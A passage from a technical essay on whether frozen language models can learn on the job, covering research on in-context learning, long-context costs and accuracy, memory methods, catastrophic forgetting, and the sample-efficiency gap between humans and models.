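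Adrian de Wynter's *Is In-Context Learning Learning?* (2025) reports a much larger test, using rules that do show in the text. It covers four language models and nine families of tasks from formal language theory. Some of these tasks need only a fixed amount of memory, like checking whether a string contains an even number of 1s, and others need more, like checking whether brackets match. Each model made 1.89 million predictions, from prompts in several styles with 0 to 100 examples. Formal tasks are useful here because a program can generate endless new strings and make them gradually less like the ones in the prompt.

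De Wynter judged the results by a standard from learning theory, under which a system learns a task if enough examples make it very likely to be nearly right. The models did learn by that standard. Their accuracy rose steadily with the number of examples, and the differences between models shrank. But what they learned was often fragile, especially with prompts that asked for step-by-step reasoning. The technology writer Ben Dickson summarises the study as showing that the process is "ad hoc" and relies on accidental statistical features of the prompt, which makes it unreliable for tasks that require more abstract understanding.

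That last finding may not hold for models trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length. Such a model can write down a candidate rule, test it on every example and drop it if one fails, which guards against patterns that hold by accident. GPT-6 Astra's success in unfamiliar games suggests that some current models do something like this. De Wynter's tests would be worth repeating on them, because the games don't allow the same control over how far each test case is from the examples.

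### TabPFN and the value of a well-built prior

If a model can only learn in context what its prior covers, one solution is to deliberately build a very wide prior, as TabPFN does for tables. TabPFN is a transformer that takes a whole table as its context, including some rows with missing answers, and predicts those answers without changing its weights. A hospital could give it the records and outcomes of past patients and have it predict the outcome for a new one.

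Noah Hollmann, Samuel Müller and colleagues described the second version in *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model*, published in *Nature* in January 2025. They trained it only on synthetic tables, millions of them. To make each table, a program generates a random set of cause-and-effect relationships, feeds random numbers through them, and records some of the resulting quantities as columns. One column becomes the answer to predict. The training data therefore contain no facts about patients or house prices, but they cover a very wide range of ways in which columns can depend on one another.

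On real datasets of up to 10,000 rows and 500 columns, this network did better than the methods that had dominated the field for two decades. In classification, it took 2.8 seconds to beat an ensemble of the strongest rivals that had been tuned for four hours. For datasets of this size, a model trained once at some expense can replace separate training for each new task, and it is more accurate.

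The main limit is table size. Every row has to fit in the context, and attention compares rows with one another, so doubling the number of rows roughly quadruples the number of comparisons. The first version of TabPFN, in 2022, was for tables of about 1,000 rows. TabPFN-2.5, from November 2025, was for up to 50,000 rows and 2,000 columns. Its developers reported that, with both models on default settings, it always beat XGBoost, a standard method based on decision trees, on classification datasets of up to 10,000 rows, and won 87% of the time on larger ones.

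TabPFN is the best case I know of for the recipe, but the Bayesian account also easily explains its success. The real tables were new to the network, but their columns probably depended on one another in ways similar to those in tables the program had generated. Hollmann and colleagues could write such a program because tables have a simple common form. Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich attempt the same thing for language with random programs. Nobody has written a program that generates something like the range of tasks in an ordinary job.

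### Learning Kalamang from a grammar book

Kalamang is a language of western New Guinea with fewer than 200 speakers and almost no presence on the web, so a language model can't have learned it in pretraining. Garrett Tanzer, Mirac Suzgun and colleagues used it in 2023 for *A Benchmark for Learning to Translate a New Language from One Grammar Book*. They gave models a word list, a small collection of translated sentences and material from a reference grammar, and asked them to translate into and out of Kalamang.

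They scored the translations from 0 to 100 by how many short runs of letters they shared with a correct translation. The best models of the time scored 44.7 when translating into English and 45.8 into Kalamang, while a person who had learned from the same materials scored 51.6 and 57.0. In 2024 Google reported that Gemini 1.5, whose context window could hold the whole book, translated into Kalamang about as well as that person. This result became a popular example of a model learning something new by reading about it.

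Seth Aycock, David Stap and colleagues then asked which part of the book had helped, in *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language from One Grammar Book?* (2024). A grammar explains rules, such as how a verb changes with its subject, and illustrates them with sentences and their translations. When the researchers tested the two separately, almost all of the improvement came from the translated sentences. They got similar results for Nepali and Guarani. They also fine-tuned a conventional translation model on the sentences, and it did about as well as a language model given the book.

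So these models had mostly used the grammar for its translated examples rather than its explanations. Grammatical information did help with other exercises, such as judging whether a sentence is well formed, and models can follow plainly stated rules, as they did with Zimmerman and colleagues' fictional languages. Those prompts contained only a few rules each, though, while a translator of Kalamang has to find the relevant ones among hundreds of pages and apply several at once. The models in this study were also two years older than today's. If newer models gained a lot from the explanations alone, that would be good evidence that they can learn in a way that goes beyond matching and copying.

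### Video models and robots

In-context learning has now appeared in models that don't work mainly with text. In *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners*, Wiedemer, Li and colleagues (2025) noted that video generators, like language models, are large generative models trained on data from across the web, and asked whether they might become equally general in vision. In Google DeepMind's *Video models are in-context learners* (2026), the researchers moved from instructions to examples, putting worked examples into the prompts of two commercial video generators, Gemini Omni 1.1 and Seedance 2.5, without changing the models' weights or design. The examples improved on zero-shot performance in a wide variety of formats, and in many vision and reasoning tasks the error rate kept falling as the researchers added more examples.

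They also tried generating several answers and keeping the best one. In a controlled task, this helped more when the prompt contained more examples, so combining the two methods improved results by more than the sum of their separate gains. These findings are good evidence that in-context learning also occurs outside text. They are weaker evidence that it extends to new tasks, because outsiders don't know what either generator saw in training.

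Paxton (2026), in *In-Context Learning Results Hint at a "GPT Moment" for Robotics*, surveys several robotic systems that watch one demonstration of a task and then carry it out without retraining. He writes that this ability doesn't seem to arise naturally in robots as it does in language models, and that developers often have to train for it by making the robot's actions depend on an earlier video. In this respect the robots are closer to RL² and the Adaptive Agent than to GPT-3.

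*In-Context Imitation Learning* (2024) presents a model that took recordings of a robot arm's movements and sensor readings as its prompt and performed tasks it had not trained on, with the objects in new arrangements. Paxton reports that another group, led by Edward Johns, has since taught a robot a thousand tasks in a day from one demonstration each. He also lists four recent systems, from Generalist, Rhoda, Ant Group's robotics team and Skild AI, that apply the approach at a much larger scale.

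Skild AI has published the most detail. Its *Introducing S1* (August 2026) described a model that watches a video of a person doing a task and translates it into its own movements. In one trial, staff filmed someone potting a plant, and the robot was doing the same task five minutes after the recording ended. S1 had never trained on potting plants, and it had to dig a hole in soil, which the company counts as a new movement. It also cooked pancakes and made pour-over coffee, in tasks that lasted up to ten minutes.

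The company also compared two models that had the same data, computing power and design, except that one took its instructions as video and the other as text. With 1,000 hours of training data, the text version completed 53% of steps on familiar tasks and the video version 43%. With 100,000 hours, the video version did better on both familiar and unfamiliar tasks, but its lead was much larger on unfamiliar ones, where it completed 66% of steps and the text version 9%.

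Skild AI ran these tests itself, on its own tasks, and has a commercial interest in the results. A video also contains far more information about a task than a sentence does, so a large part of the gap may reflect how poorly words describe a movement rather than how well the robot learns. The 66% success rate is for single steps, and a person stepped in after failures so that the robot could attempt the rest. If the steps were independent, a robot with that rate would finish a ten-step task on its own less than 2% of the time. S1 often retries after a mistake, so the true figure may be higher, but the robot is still far from reliable enough to work unsupervised.

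S1 still worked when the company moved the objects 30 centimetres from where they were in the demonstration video or replaced them with others that had the same use. It did much worse when half of the actions had to switch to the opposite arm, which required a different plan from the one in the video.

Skild AI then fine-tuned the text version on the unfamiliar tasks to see how many demonstrations it would need to match S1, which had been shown one video. It needed about 380. With 2,000, it completed 86% of steps, 20 percentage points more than S1.

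## Whether a context window can replace changes to the weights

In Skild AI's robot tests, fine-tuning overtook learning from a video once it had enough demonstrations. Experiments with text show similar results, with learning from the context working well when there is little data and training working better when there is a lot. A model that stays in a job for months will gather a lot of data, so to do without changing its weights, the context, or something like it, has to keep up with training as that data accumulates.

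### The memory a long context takes up

When a model writes a new token, it doesn't recompute the keys and values of all the earlier ones. It keeps them in what engineers call the key-value cache. Every layer stores one key and one value per token for each of its key-value heads, so

memory = 2 × layers × key-value heads × head size × bytes per number × tokens.

With 80 layers, 8 key-value heads of size 128 and 2 bytes per number, this comes to 327,680 bytes for each token.

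| Tokens in the context | Size of the cache |
|---|---|
| 16,000 | 5 GB |
| 256,000 | 84 GB |
| 1 million | 328 GB |
| 10 million | 3.3 TB |
| 100 million | 33 TB |

The 70 billion weights of Meta's Llama 3 70B take up 140 GB, so its key-value cache outgrows them at about 427,000 tokens. All users can share one copy of the weights, but each needs a separate cache.

Plain text takes about four bytes per token, so the cache is some 80,000 times larger than the text it came from. By contrast, Llama 3's weights amount to less than a hundredth of a byte for each of the roughly 15 trillion tokens Meta trained it on. The weights can't hold a transcript of what the model read, only whatever helped it predict a great deal of other text. The context is therefore better for storing exact details, and the weights for anything that took millions of pages to learn.

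A long context also slows the model down, because every new token attends to everything before it. Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues (2026), in *You don't need long context*, measured the cost for three open models on rented chips. Generating a token with a window of 256,000 tokens cost 3.6, 5.6 and 7 times as much as with a window of 16,000. Customers rarely notice, since most companies charge the same price per token at any context length.

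Rereading a manual for every request also takes computation. Training takes three times as much computation per token as reading, so fine-tuning with ten passes over the manual takes as much as reading it thirty times. After thirty requests, fine-tuning is the choice that takes less computation. A company can avoid the rereading by saving the manual's cache, but the cache for a manual of 100,000 tokens takes up 33 GB.

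Amodei told Patel that longer contexts are "an engineering and inference problem", not a research problem. For memory, the arithmetic is mostly consistent with his claim. In some recent models, most layers attend only to nearby tokens. In Step 3.7 Flash, one of the models that Belcak and colleagues ran, three in four layers cover a window of 512 tokens. Using this design in the example above would shrink the million-token cache to about 82 GB. Context windows of a million tokens are now common among leading models. But Patel had asked about six months of learning on the job, for which he suggested 10 million or 100 million tokens. At 100 million, even the smaller cache would need about 8 TB per user.

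### How accuracy changes with length

Patel also mentioned reports that models make worse use of a context as it gets longer. Amodei said this may happen because a company trains a model on short contexts and then serves it with long ones. If so, training on longer contexts should fix the problem.

The best recent evidence comes from *LEAPS* (Yen, Mani and colleagues, 2026), which tested 30 models on inputs of 8,000 to 512,000 tokens. Most earlier tests measured recall, meaning whether a model can find a fact in a long text, and the leading models now do this almost perfectly. *LEAPS* instead has six tasks that require keeping track of a changing situation, such as which cup hides a ball after many swaps, and six that require learning a pattern from many observations. In one of the pattern tasks, a model reads a long record of a strong chess player's games and predicts that player's next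 move in a new position. In another, it learns how a fictional conference chair ranks papers and then ranks new ones. Patel wants his video editors to learn his tastes in much the same way.

Models with nearly identical recall scores differed widely on these tasks, and performance fell as the input grew, by as much as 80% between 8,000 and 128,000 tokens. On the cup task and two similar ones, leading models often did no better at 512,000 tokens than a simple guessing strategy. But Yen and colleagues told the models not to use code, and an agent at work could track the cups with a short program, so those failures matter less than they seem to.

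The decline in pattern learning is more damaging, since more observations should make a pattern easier to learn. An estimate of how often a rock-paper-scissors player chooses rock will typically be off by about 5 percentage points after 100 games and by about half a point after 10,000. The models sometimes improved up to a moderate length but got worse at long lengths. Models that reason before answering frequently did worse than the base models they came from, because they ran out of tokens or oversimplified the task.

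The difficulty of the question also affects how well a model uses a long context. In *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026), models including GPT 5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 did well on easy questions about texts of 128,000 tokens, but their scores fell sharply as the questions got harder. A model may therefore be able to accept and search a million tokens but reason over far fewer.

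Training a model on longer contexts to improve its handling of long texts may also make it somewhat worse at short ones. *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026) compares models pretrained with windows of different lengths. Models trained with intermediate windows generally did best, and accuracy on multiple-choice questions fell with longer windows. On LAMBADA, a test with relatively long passages, the best window was 2,048 tokens. All of these test texts were short by current standards, so the results don't rule out that training with longer windows helps with long inputs.

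None of this refutes Amodei, because outsiders don't know how much long text the leading models trained on. But he was explaining why accuracy drops, and larger memory chips won't fix that.

### Learning the same facts from context and from training

Capacity and price would matter less if a model could use what it learned equally well from its weights or its context. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2025) tested this with Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. The researchers invented facts that couldn't have appeared in the model's pretraining data. They then either fine-tuned the model on documents containing those facts or put the documents in its context, and asked questions that the documents answered only indirectly.

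One set of 3,600 examples described fictional celebrities. For some celebrities, the name always came before the description, as in "Daphne Barrington directed" a certain film. The test gave the description and asked for the right name out of four, so random guessing would be right 25% of the time. Gemini was right nearly every time with the whole set in its context, but almost never after fine-tuning on the same set. The fine-tuned model did worse than chance because it preferred names that had come after a description in training, and those belonged to other celebrities.

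The failure probably occurs because the model is trained to predict what comes next. A sentence that starts with the name trains it to produce the description after the name, but does not directly train it to produce the name after the description. When the sentence is in the context, attention can match the description in the question to the one in the text and retrieve the name just before it.

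Context had a smaller advantage in the other tests, which included a hundred comparisons between made-up creatures, a set of syllogisms, and 2,200 short articles about 110 categories of animals and objects, with nonsense words in place of the real ones. Fine-tuning produced some correct reversals in the articles, perhaps because other facts supported the same answer. Neither method did well on categories for which the articles gave only one fact.

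Lampinen and colleagues also found several weaknesses in learning from context. For the largest document sets, they gave the model only an eighth of the documents, because larger numbers interfered with one another. When they replaced the celebrities' names with nonsense, accuracy in context dropped considerably. A smaller version of Gemini did worse on some questions with the documents in context than after fine-tuning. In a separate test on learning an invented procedure for transforming formulas, learning from context worked better than fine-tuning with few examples but hardly improved with more, while fine-tuning improved steadily.

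Their remedy uses the context to prepare the training data. The model first rewrites each sentence in other words and in reverse. Then, with all the documents in its context, it writes out what follows from each one combined with the rest. The researchers add all this text to the original documents, split it into separate sentences where that helps, and fine-tune on the result. Given only the question, the fine-tuned model did about as well on the celebrities as the model with all the documents in context, and better on many of the other questions.

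The extra text contained only consequences of the original facts. So the weights could hold those facts in a usable form, but training on the raw documents didn't store them that way. This counts against critics of frozen models, who tend to assume that updating the weights is automatically a deeper way of learning than reading. But the best results came from doing both, which a model with frozen weights can't do.

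### Notes, compaction and trained caches

The simplest way to carry what a model learned in one context into the next is to write it down. In compaction, the model summarises its work so far, and the harness (the software around the model) replaces the old conversation with a new one that begins with the summary. The model can also save notes in files and read them when it needs them.

Belcak and colleagues tested how much accuracy models lose when their contexts are compacted frequently. They used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT 5.6 Sol on long tasks, such as fixing bugs in real software, and on questions about long documents, which the models could read a piece at a time. Compaction kept the contexts short, typically between 16,000 and 50,000 tokens, with little or no loss of accuracy. On the software tasks, performance didn't collapse even when the models took only one action before each fresh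 start.

Given this result, the memory calculation matters much less, because an agent that works well with 50,000 tokens needs 16 GB rather than 328 GB. The result is less informative about learning on the job, because a software project records the work, and an agent that starts afresh can open the files and see what it has already changed. The benchmarks also measure whether a model can finish a task, but rarely whether finishing one task makes it better at the next.

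A summary's usefulness depends on what it includes. InfoQ's *Context Language Models* (2026) reports that researchers at Meta, MIT and the University of Washington have built models that edit their own context instead of following fixed rules for summarising and retrieving, with large gains in performance and efficiency. Better editing still won't help with skills that nobody can put into words. A few pages of advice can stop a chess player from repeating an opening mistake, but they won't turn a beginner into a grandmaster. Written notes may also fail to convey the skill of the biologist in Patel's essay, if she can recognise a macrophage but can't say exactly how.

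A trained cache can hold things that no text expresses. Gupta, Isola and colleagues (2026) used an existing method called prefix tuning in *ReasonCACHE*. Normally, the keys and values in a cache come from passing text through the frozen weights. Prefix tuning adds extra key-value pairs at every layer, ahead of those from the text. Gradient descent then adjusts only these pairs to improve the model's next-token predictions on the training examples. After training, the developer saves the pairs and loads them at the start of each session. For the 80-layer model above, 1,024 pairs at each key-value head would take up 336 MB, as much as 1,024 tokens of ordinary text.

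Gupta and colleagues compared the trained cache with putting examples in the prompt, with full fine-tuning, and with LoRA, which saves resources by training only a small addition to the weights. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the trained cache scored 44.8 percentage points higher than the best prompt of examples and used 90% less computation to answer. It reached 50% accuracy with 59% less training data than LoRA. Adding more examples to the prompt eventually made the results worse, while the trained cache kept improving with more data. On difficult science questions (GPQA-Diamond), it scored 41.9%, ahead of both kinds of fine-tuning. No method helped with competition mathematics, where scores stayed at about 13% or fell. The models were small and old, so the comparison between methods matters more than the scores.

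The weights never change, so a defender of frozen models could count the trained cache as a success. But training the cache requires gradient descent on many examples, as fine-tuning does, and a released model normally lacks that step. The experiment suggests that where a system stores what it has learned matters less than how it learns. The cache does have one clear advantage, because a developer can remove it to get the original model back.

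### Forgetting and loss of plasticity

Repeatedly changing a network's weights can make it forget what it learned earlier (catastrophic forgetting) and can gradually make it worse at learning anything new (loss of plasticity).

Forgetting happens because different tasks share the same weights. Take a network with two weights that multiplies each by an input and adds the results. It has learned task A, where the inputs (1, 1) should give 2, with both weights equal to 1. Task B now requires the inputs (1, 0) to give 3. The second input is zero, so gradient descent on task B changes only the first weight, from 1 to 3. The network is now right about B, but its answer for A has gone from 2 to 4. In general, for a linear network, one training step on B changes the answer for A by

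η × (error on B) × (*x*ᴬ · *x*ᴮ),

where η is the step size and the last factor is the dot product of the two inputs. Tasks interfere to the extent that their inputs overlap.

Weights of 3 and −1 would solve both tasks, so this network had enough capacity. It forgot A because nothing in the training on B penalised mistakes on A. Mixing old examples with the new ones solves the problem here, and developers do the same when they extend a model's training. Doing this every day for a model trained on trillions of tokens would be very expensive, and a small sample of old data protects only the skills it covers.

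Shibhansh Dohare, Richard Sutton and colleagues demonstrated the other kind of damage in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (*Nature*, 2024). They trained a network on a long series of tasks of about equal difficulty, each of which was to tell two kinds of picture apart. They tested it only on the current task, so forgetting couldn't affect the score. Accuracy still fell from about 89% on early tasks to about 77% by the 2,000th, roughly the level of a network with no hidden layers.

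A new network starts with small, random weights, which give gradient descent many different features to build on. Long training reduces this variety. Some units stop responding to any input, so gradient descent can no longer adjust them, and others come to duplicate one another. The weights also grow so large that a normal gradient step hardly changes what the network does.

Continual backpropagation restores the variety a little at a time. It scores each hidden unit's usefulness by how active the unit is and how large its outgoing weights are. At regular intervals, it replaces a few of the least useful units, skipping any it replaced recently. It gives each new unit random incoming weights and sets the outgoing weights to zero, so the replacement doesn't disturb the network's current answers. Ordinary training then makes the new units useful. With this procedure, the networks kept learning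 through thousands of tasks.

The method does much less to prevent forgetting. It avoids replacing useful units, but ordinary gradient descent can still change their weights, as it did in the example with two tasks. Sutton's confidence that the same ideas can cure forgetting therefore goes beyond what these experiments showed, and the networks were tiny compared with a language model.

### Nested learning and sleep

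Another approach is to let some weights change quickly and others slowly. In *Nested Learning*, Behrouz and colleagues propose a chain of feedforward blocks that learn at speeds between those of in-context learning and pretraining. One block might update its weights every thousand tokens and the next every ten thousand. Each block adds up its corrections over that interval and then applies them together. The fast blocks adapt to the current task and soon lose what they learned, while the slow ones keep more of it. The model can partly recover what a fast block loses if a slower one still holds it. Their test model, Hope, combines this chain with a component that learns its own update rule.

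Updating blocks at different speeds postpones forgetting but doesn't prevent it, because the slow blocks still have to overwrite old weights to make room. *Language Models Need Sleep* (Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues, 2026) therefore adds periods in which the model takes in nothing new and reorganises what it has already learned. Google Research presented the idea to a wider audience in *The sleep framework* on 27 October 2026.

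Sleep starts when a fast block is due for an update, and its first stage moves knowledge to a slower block:

1. The system calculates the fast block's new weights but doesn't apply them yet.
2. It makes a second version of the model that has those new weights and a small set of unused parameters in the slower block.
3. It trains only the unused parameters, until the second version gives the same answers as the first. The models write the practice text themselves.
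4. It applies the update, keeps the newly trained parameters and clears the temporary ones in the fast block.

All the older parameters in the slower block stay fixed, so the new knowledge can't overwrite them. But the model uses up more parameters every time it sleeps. The researchers suggest setting aside a reserve of parameters when building the model, though this reserve would eventually run out.

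In the second stage, called dreaming, the model writes practice texts about recent material, with some unrelated knowledge mixed in at random. The system selects the most promising texts, fine-tunes a separate copy of the model on each, and rewards the model for texts that improved the copy's performance.

In one experiment, models had to learn to translate from Manchu and then from Kalamang. With ordinary in-context learning, performance dropped sharply when the model had to learn both languages. The version of Hope with three levels of consolidation did nearly as well as when it learned each language alone. With ordinary fine-tuning, the model lost at least one of the languages.

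Another experiment gave a model a passage to learn and then asked about it with the passage removed.

| Method | Accuracy after one passage | Accuracy after 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| No training on the passage | 31.9% | 31.9% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 33.4% | 32.0% |
| SEAL, an earlier method in which a model writes its own training data | 46.7% | 43.2% |
| Sleep without dreaming | 35.7% | 36.2% |
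| Full sleep method | 48.9% | 46.2% |

Fine-tuning on the raw passage barely helped, and most of the gain came from text the model wrote for itself. Lampinen and colleagues found the same with their invented facts. But even with the full method, the model correctly answered fewer than half of the questions about a passage it had just studied, and its lead over SEAL was small. The models in these experiments had at most eight billion parameters, and a few hundred passages are far less than a year's work. Sleep is a promising way to reduce forgetting, but nobody has shown that it works in a model as large as the leading ones.

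### How to tell whether frozen weights are a binding limit

Suppose several copies of one model do the same job in the biologist's laboratory for six months, with the same slides, corrections and computing budget. The first copy has frozen weights, a long context and its own notes. The second also has a long context and its own notes, but it updates its weights, with old material mixed in to limit forgetting. Every week, the researchers test both on new slides and on a fixed set of unrelated skills.

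Frozen weights would be holding the first copy back if the second went on improving after the first had levelled off, without losing its other skills. A gap between them could also mean that the first copy took poor notes. To rule this out, the researchers could give it a longer window and notes by an experienced member of the laboratory. If the gap remained, the first copy would be missing knowledge that the model can't get by reading. A third copy, with frozen weights and a trained cache, would help to show why the first fell behind. If the third copy did as well as the second, the first would have fallen behind because it wasn't trained on its experience, and it would make little difference whether that training changed the weights or the cache.

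If the first copy kept up for the whole six months, that would be strong evidence against Sutton and Javed, at least for this kind of work. Smaller comparisons are already possible. *Infinite-Parameter LLMs* (Hernández-Lobato, 2026) proposes a model that turns each user's data into temporary changes to its weights, and a protocol for comparing this method with putting the same data in the prompt or in a searchable store. Tests in which a model plays the same game repeatedly are also short versions of the experiment.

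When one copy of a model learns only from its context and another has its weights trained, the length of the test affects which does better, because training tends to catch up as the number of examples grows. A one-afternoon trial would therefore favour the frozen copy, even if the trained copy would have done better over six months in the laboratory.

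## How large the gap in sample efficiency between people and models is

Training matches learning from context only when it has enough examples, and people seem to need far fewer examples than training does. The size of this gap depends on what one counts and what one expects the learner to achieve.

### Words heard and tokens read

A child has heard roughly 100 million words by the age of 12, though extrapolating from recordings of children under four gives only tens of millions. Developers of several large open models report training on far more text: 14.8 trillion tokens for DeepSeek-V3, 15 trillion for Llama 3.1, 36 trillion for Qwen 3 and 40 trillion for Llama 4 Scout. A token is about three quarters of an English word, so these models trained on about 11 to 30 trillion words, or 110,000 to 300,000 times the 100 million a child has heard.

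Other published ratios range from ten thousand to a million. Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich get a million because they count only the tens of millions of words a child needs to become fluent. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, a 2026 LessWrong essay, gives the lowest figure, "four orders of magnitude", although the corpus sizes it lists imply a gap of more than five.

All of these ratios compare a person and a model that have learned different things. A large model's training text also covers law, medicine and dozens of programming languages, which no 12-year-old has mastered. A fairer test is to train a model on as many words as a child encounters and see what it learns.

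Since 2023, the BabyLM Challenge has invited researchers to train language models on limited text. Its two main tracks allow fewer than 10 million and fewer than 100 million words, and its benchmarks concentrate on syntax, according to *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026). *BabyBabelLM* (2025) reports that only 39% of the text in the first edition was of a kind that children plausibly meet, and that the rest included Wikipedia. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Wilcox and colleagues, 2025) reports that the winning entries in that edition did better than models trained on trillions of words.

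More ordinary models do less well when trained on little text. In *Rethinking Pre-pretraining*, Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026) trained some on 100 million tokens of web text. These models picked the grammatical sentence out of a pair about 72% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Careful design can nearly close the gap for English grammar, but grammar is only a small part of what a 12-year-old has learned.

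### The argument that most of the gap dissolves

The LessWrong essay, written by the person who argued with Byrnes about learning to drive, falls between the critics and the defenders of the current approach. It attributes most of the apparent gap to four differences. People start a task with rich priors, while the networks in the most striking comparisons start from random weights. Children learn from sight, sound and touch as well as from words. Brains are much larger than models, and they probably also practise inside a learned model of the world, which current language models do not do in training.

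The essay does not estimate how much each cause contributes, and notes that their weights vary between comparisons. It also argues against two popular explanations. Carefully ordered lessons are unlikely to explain the gap, since BabyLM entries that ordered their text from easy to hard gained little. The brain also probably doesn't have a much better rule for adjusting its connections, because the biologically plausible rules researchers have proposed do no better than ordinary gradient descent on computer chips, and often do worse.

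On this view, known techniques will close the rest of the gap, but most of them get more out of each example by using more computation. The essay therefore rejects both Byrnes's guess about the gaming graphics card and Bouchard's conclusion that human-level AI is far off. It adds that models could remain a hundred times less efficient than people and still replace many workers, because a trained model is cheap to copy.

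### What people bring to a new game

The best evidence on priors comes from an experiment that kept people from using some of them. Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, built a simple platform game in which the player has to fetch a key and reach a door while avoiding spikes and monsters. They told players only the controls. They then redrew the game in several ways without changing its layout or shortest solution, and recruited 120 new players for each version.

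| Change to the game | Average time to finish | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8 minutes | 3.3 |
| Ladders need an unusual sequence of keys | 3.6 minutes | 6 |
| Objects appear as plain blocks | 4.3 minutes | 11.1 |
| Empty space looks like platforms and ladders | 4.7 minutes | 10.7 |
| Objects have misleading pictures, such as ice cream for spikes | 6.1 minutes | 13.7 |
| Empty space is disguised and no two platforms look alike | 7.6 minutes | 14.8 |
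| Plain blocks are hidden among decoys | 7.7 minutes | 20.2 |
| All these visual cues are hidden at once | 20 minutes | 40 |

Knowing what a key or a spike is mattered less than two more basic assumptions, that distinct objects are worth investigating and that things that look alike behave alike. With all the cues hidden, players wandered almost at random. The 20-minute average probably understates the difficulty, because the time limit was 30 minutes and so many players gave up that the researchers raised the pay from $1 to $2.25.

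Priors therefore account for a large part of human speed, but not all of it. In the same study, people needed about 3,000 key presses on a smaller game, while a reinforcement-learning agent needed about 4 million, or 1,300 times as many. When the researchers redrew that game without its familiar pictures, people needed about 6,500 and the agent still needed about 4 million, so the ratio fell to about 600. If hiding every cue slowed people elevenfold here too, as it did in the larger game, they would still be more than a hundred times as efficient as the agent.

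Prior knowledge also explains some of the remaining gap. Players of the hardest version still knew that things fall, that the left arrow moves a character left and that games have goals. Turning the screen on its side raised the time to about three minutes, as did reversing the arrow keys. Dubey and colleagues also made a version with hidden cues, reversed gravity and scrambled keys, and had great trouble finishing it themselves even though they had played hundreds of rounds of an earlier version. The agent used a method from 2017 and had no experience of anything but this game.

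A comment under the LessWrong essay cites research in which programmers built assumptions about objects, physics, agents and goals into a learning system by hand. The system learned Atari-style games nearly as efficiently as people do. The essay's critics replied that the system was not deep learning, so its results are weak evidence of what a neural network could do. The results do support the essay's claim that the right assumptions can account for most of a learner's sample efficiency.

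Strong priors can also hurt performance. In another of Dubey and colleagues' games, thirty people saw a robot and a princess and went straight to the princess, which ended the game. An agent that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward because it found prizes hidden in the empty space.

### How much a child sees

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, has argued that a child takes in far more data than a language model. By his estimate, two million optic nerve fibres each carry 10 bytes a second, which adds up to about 1.15 million gigabytes over the 16,000 hours a child is awake by the age of four. A corpus of 10 trillion tokens takes up about 20,000 gigabytes, so the child has received 57 times as much.

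The essay corrects these figures. Measurements on guinea pigs suggest about 10 *bits* a second for each fibre, not 10 bytes, and the two eyes see nearly the same thing, so the second eye adds only about a fifth. Over 200 million waking seconds to the age of 12, the total is

1 million × 10 × 1.2 × 200 million = 2.4 × 10¹⁵ bits.

A corpus of 40 trillion tokens, at about 4 bits of information each, holds 1.6 × 10¹⁴ bits. The child still receives more bits, but only 15 times as many. Even this overstates the child's lead in information, since one moment of vision is usually much like the moment before.

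Byrnes's point about the abilities of blind and deafblind people counts against the sensory explanation, but how strongly depends on how much of the data each sense supplies. He recalls that vision supplies over 99%, though he had not checked the figure and says the calculation is controversial. If he is right, a blind child receives at most 2.4 × 10¹³ bits from the other senses, about a seventh of what the text corpus holds, and the sensory explanation fails. The essay, however, guesses that adding hearing, touch, balance and the other senses would double the visual figure. A blind child would then lose only half the data, and few would expect that to make much difference.

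Counting bits may be the wrong approach in any case. Another comment points out that people choose much of what they experience, so they can look for information they lack and get their own mistakes corrected, while a model in pretraining gets whatever text comes next. A small amount of well-chosen data could be more useful than a larger, unselected amount.

### Practice in imagination

A learner with little real experience can also learn to predict what its actions will lead to, then use those predictions to try out actions without taking them. Researchers call this model-based reinforcement learning, and the essay describes it as the main algorithmic advantage that brains have over today's language models.

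Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *EfficientZero V2*, tested a game-playing system on 26 Atari games, with about two hours of play for each. Before every move, the system searches through several predicted futures and chooses the most promising action. It also re-evaluates old experience using its latest predictions and learns from it again. On a scale where random play scores 0 and a human player scores 1, its mean score was 2.43 and its median was 1.29.

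A few games raise the average substantially. The system scored 13.8 on Breakout and 12.4 on Demon Attack, and without those two results the total over 26 games would fall by more than 40%. It beat the human score on 15 games but did very badly on some of the others, earning about 100 points in Private Eye, where the human player earned 69,571, and none in Freeway. It tends to beat the human score in games with quick reactions and frequent rewards, and to fall short in those that require long exploration before any reward.

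The essay attributes the losses to the missing priors that Dubey and colleagues studied. It adds that innate drives such as curiosity may help people, since Agent57, a system that rewards itself for finding anything new, beat the standard human score on all 57 games of a larger Atari set. However, Agent57 needed far more than two hours of play.

Minecraft is a harder test, because finding a diamond takes an experienced player about 20 minutes and some 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) describes a system that learned to find diamonds from scratch within 100 million steps of play. Its successor, Dreamer 4, trained without playing the game (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, 2025). It learned from 2,541 hours of recorded human play to generate video of what would happen next, then practised entirely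 within its generated video.

Dreamer 4 made a stone pickaxe in over 90% of its one-hour test games, made an iron pickaxe in 29% and found a diamond in 0.7%. A system that started from a general model of images and text, and learned only by imitating the recordings, made an iron pickaxe in 11%. Imagined practice clearly helped, but Dreamer 4 still almost never reached the goal of finding a diamond, even with 2,541 hours of recordings, equal to more than three months of continuous play.

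Hafner and colleagues also report a more encouraging result for sample efficiency. When they withheld the record of players' key presses for all but 100 hours of video, the system still predicted the effects of actions nearly as well as with the full record. It had learned most of what it needed from video alone, which is plentiful.

Byrnes objects that imagined practice still counts as practice. His example is AlphaZero, a board-game program that trained on 40 million games against itself. If someone showed that it needed only 100 games on a real board to learn the rules and could simulate the other 39,999,900 internally, he would find that interesting but would still consider the 40 million a very important fact about how AlphaZero learns. People stop attending to the world while they replay a memory or imagine a chess game, so their rehearsal replaces experience rather than adding to it.

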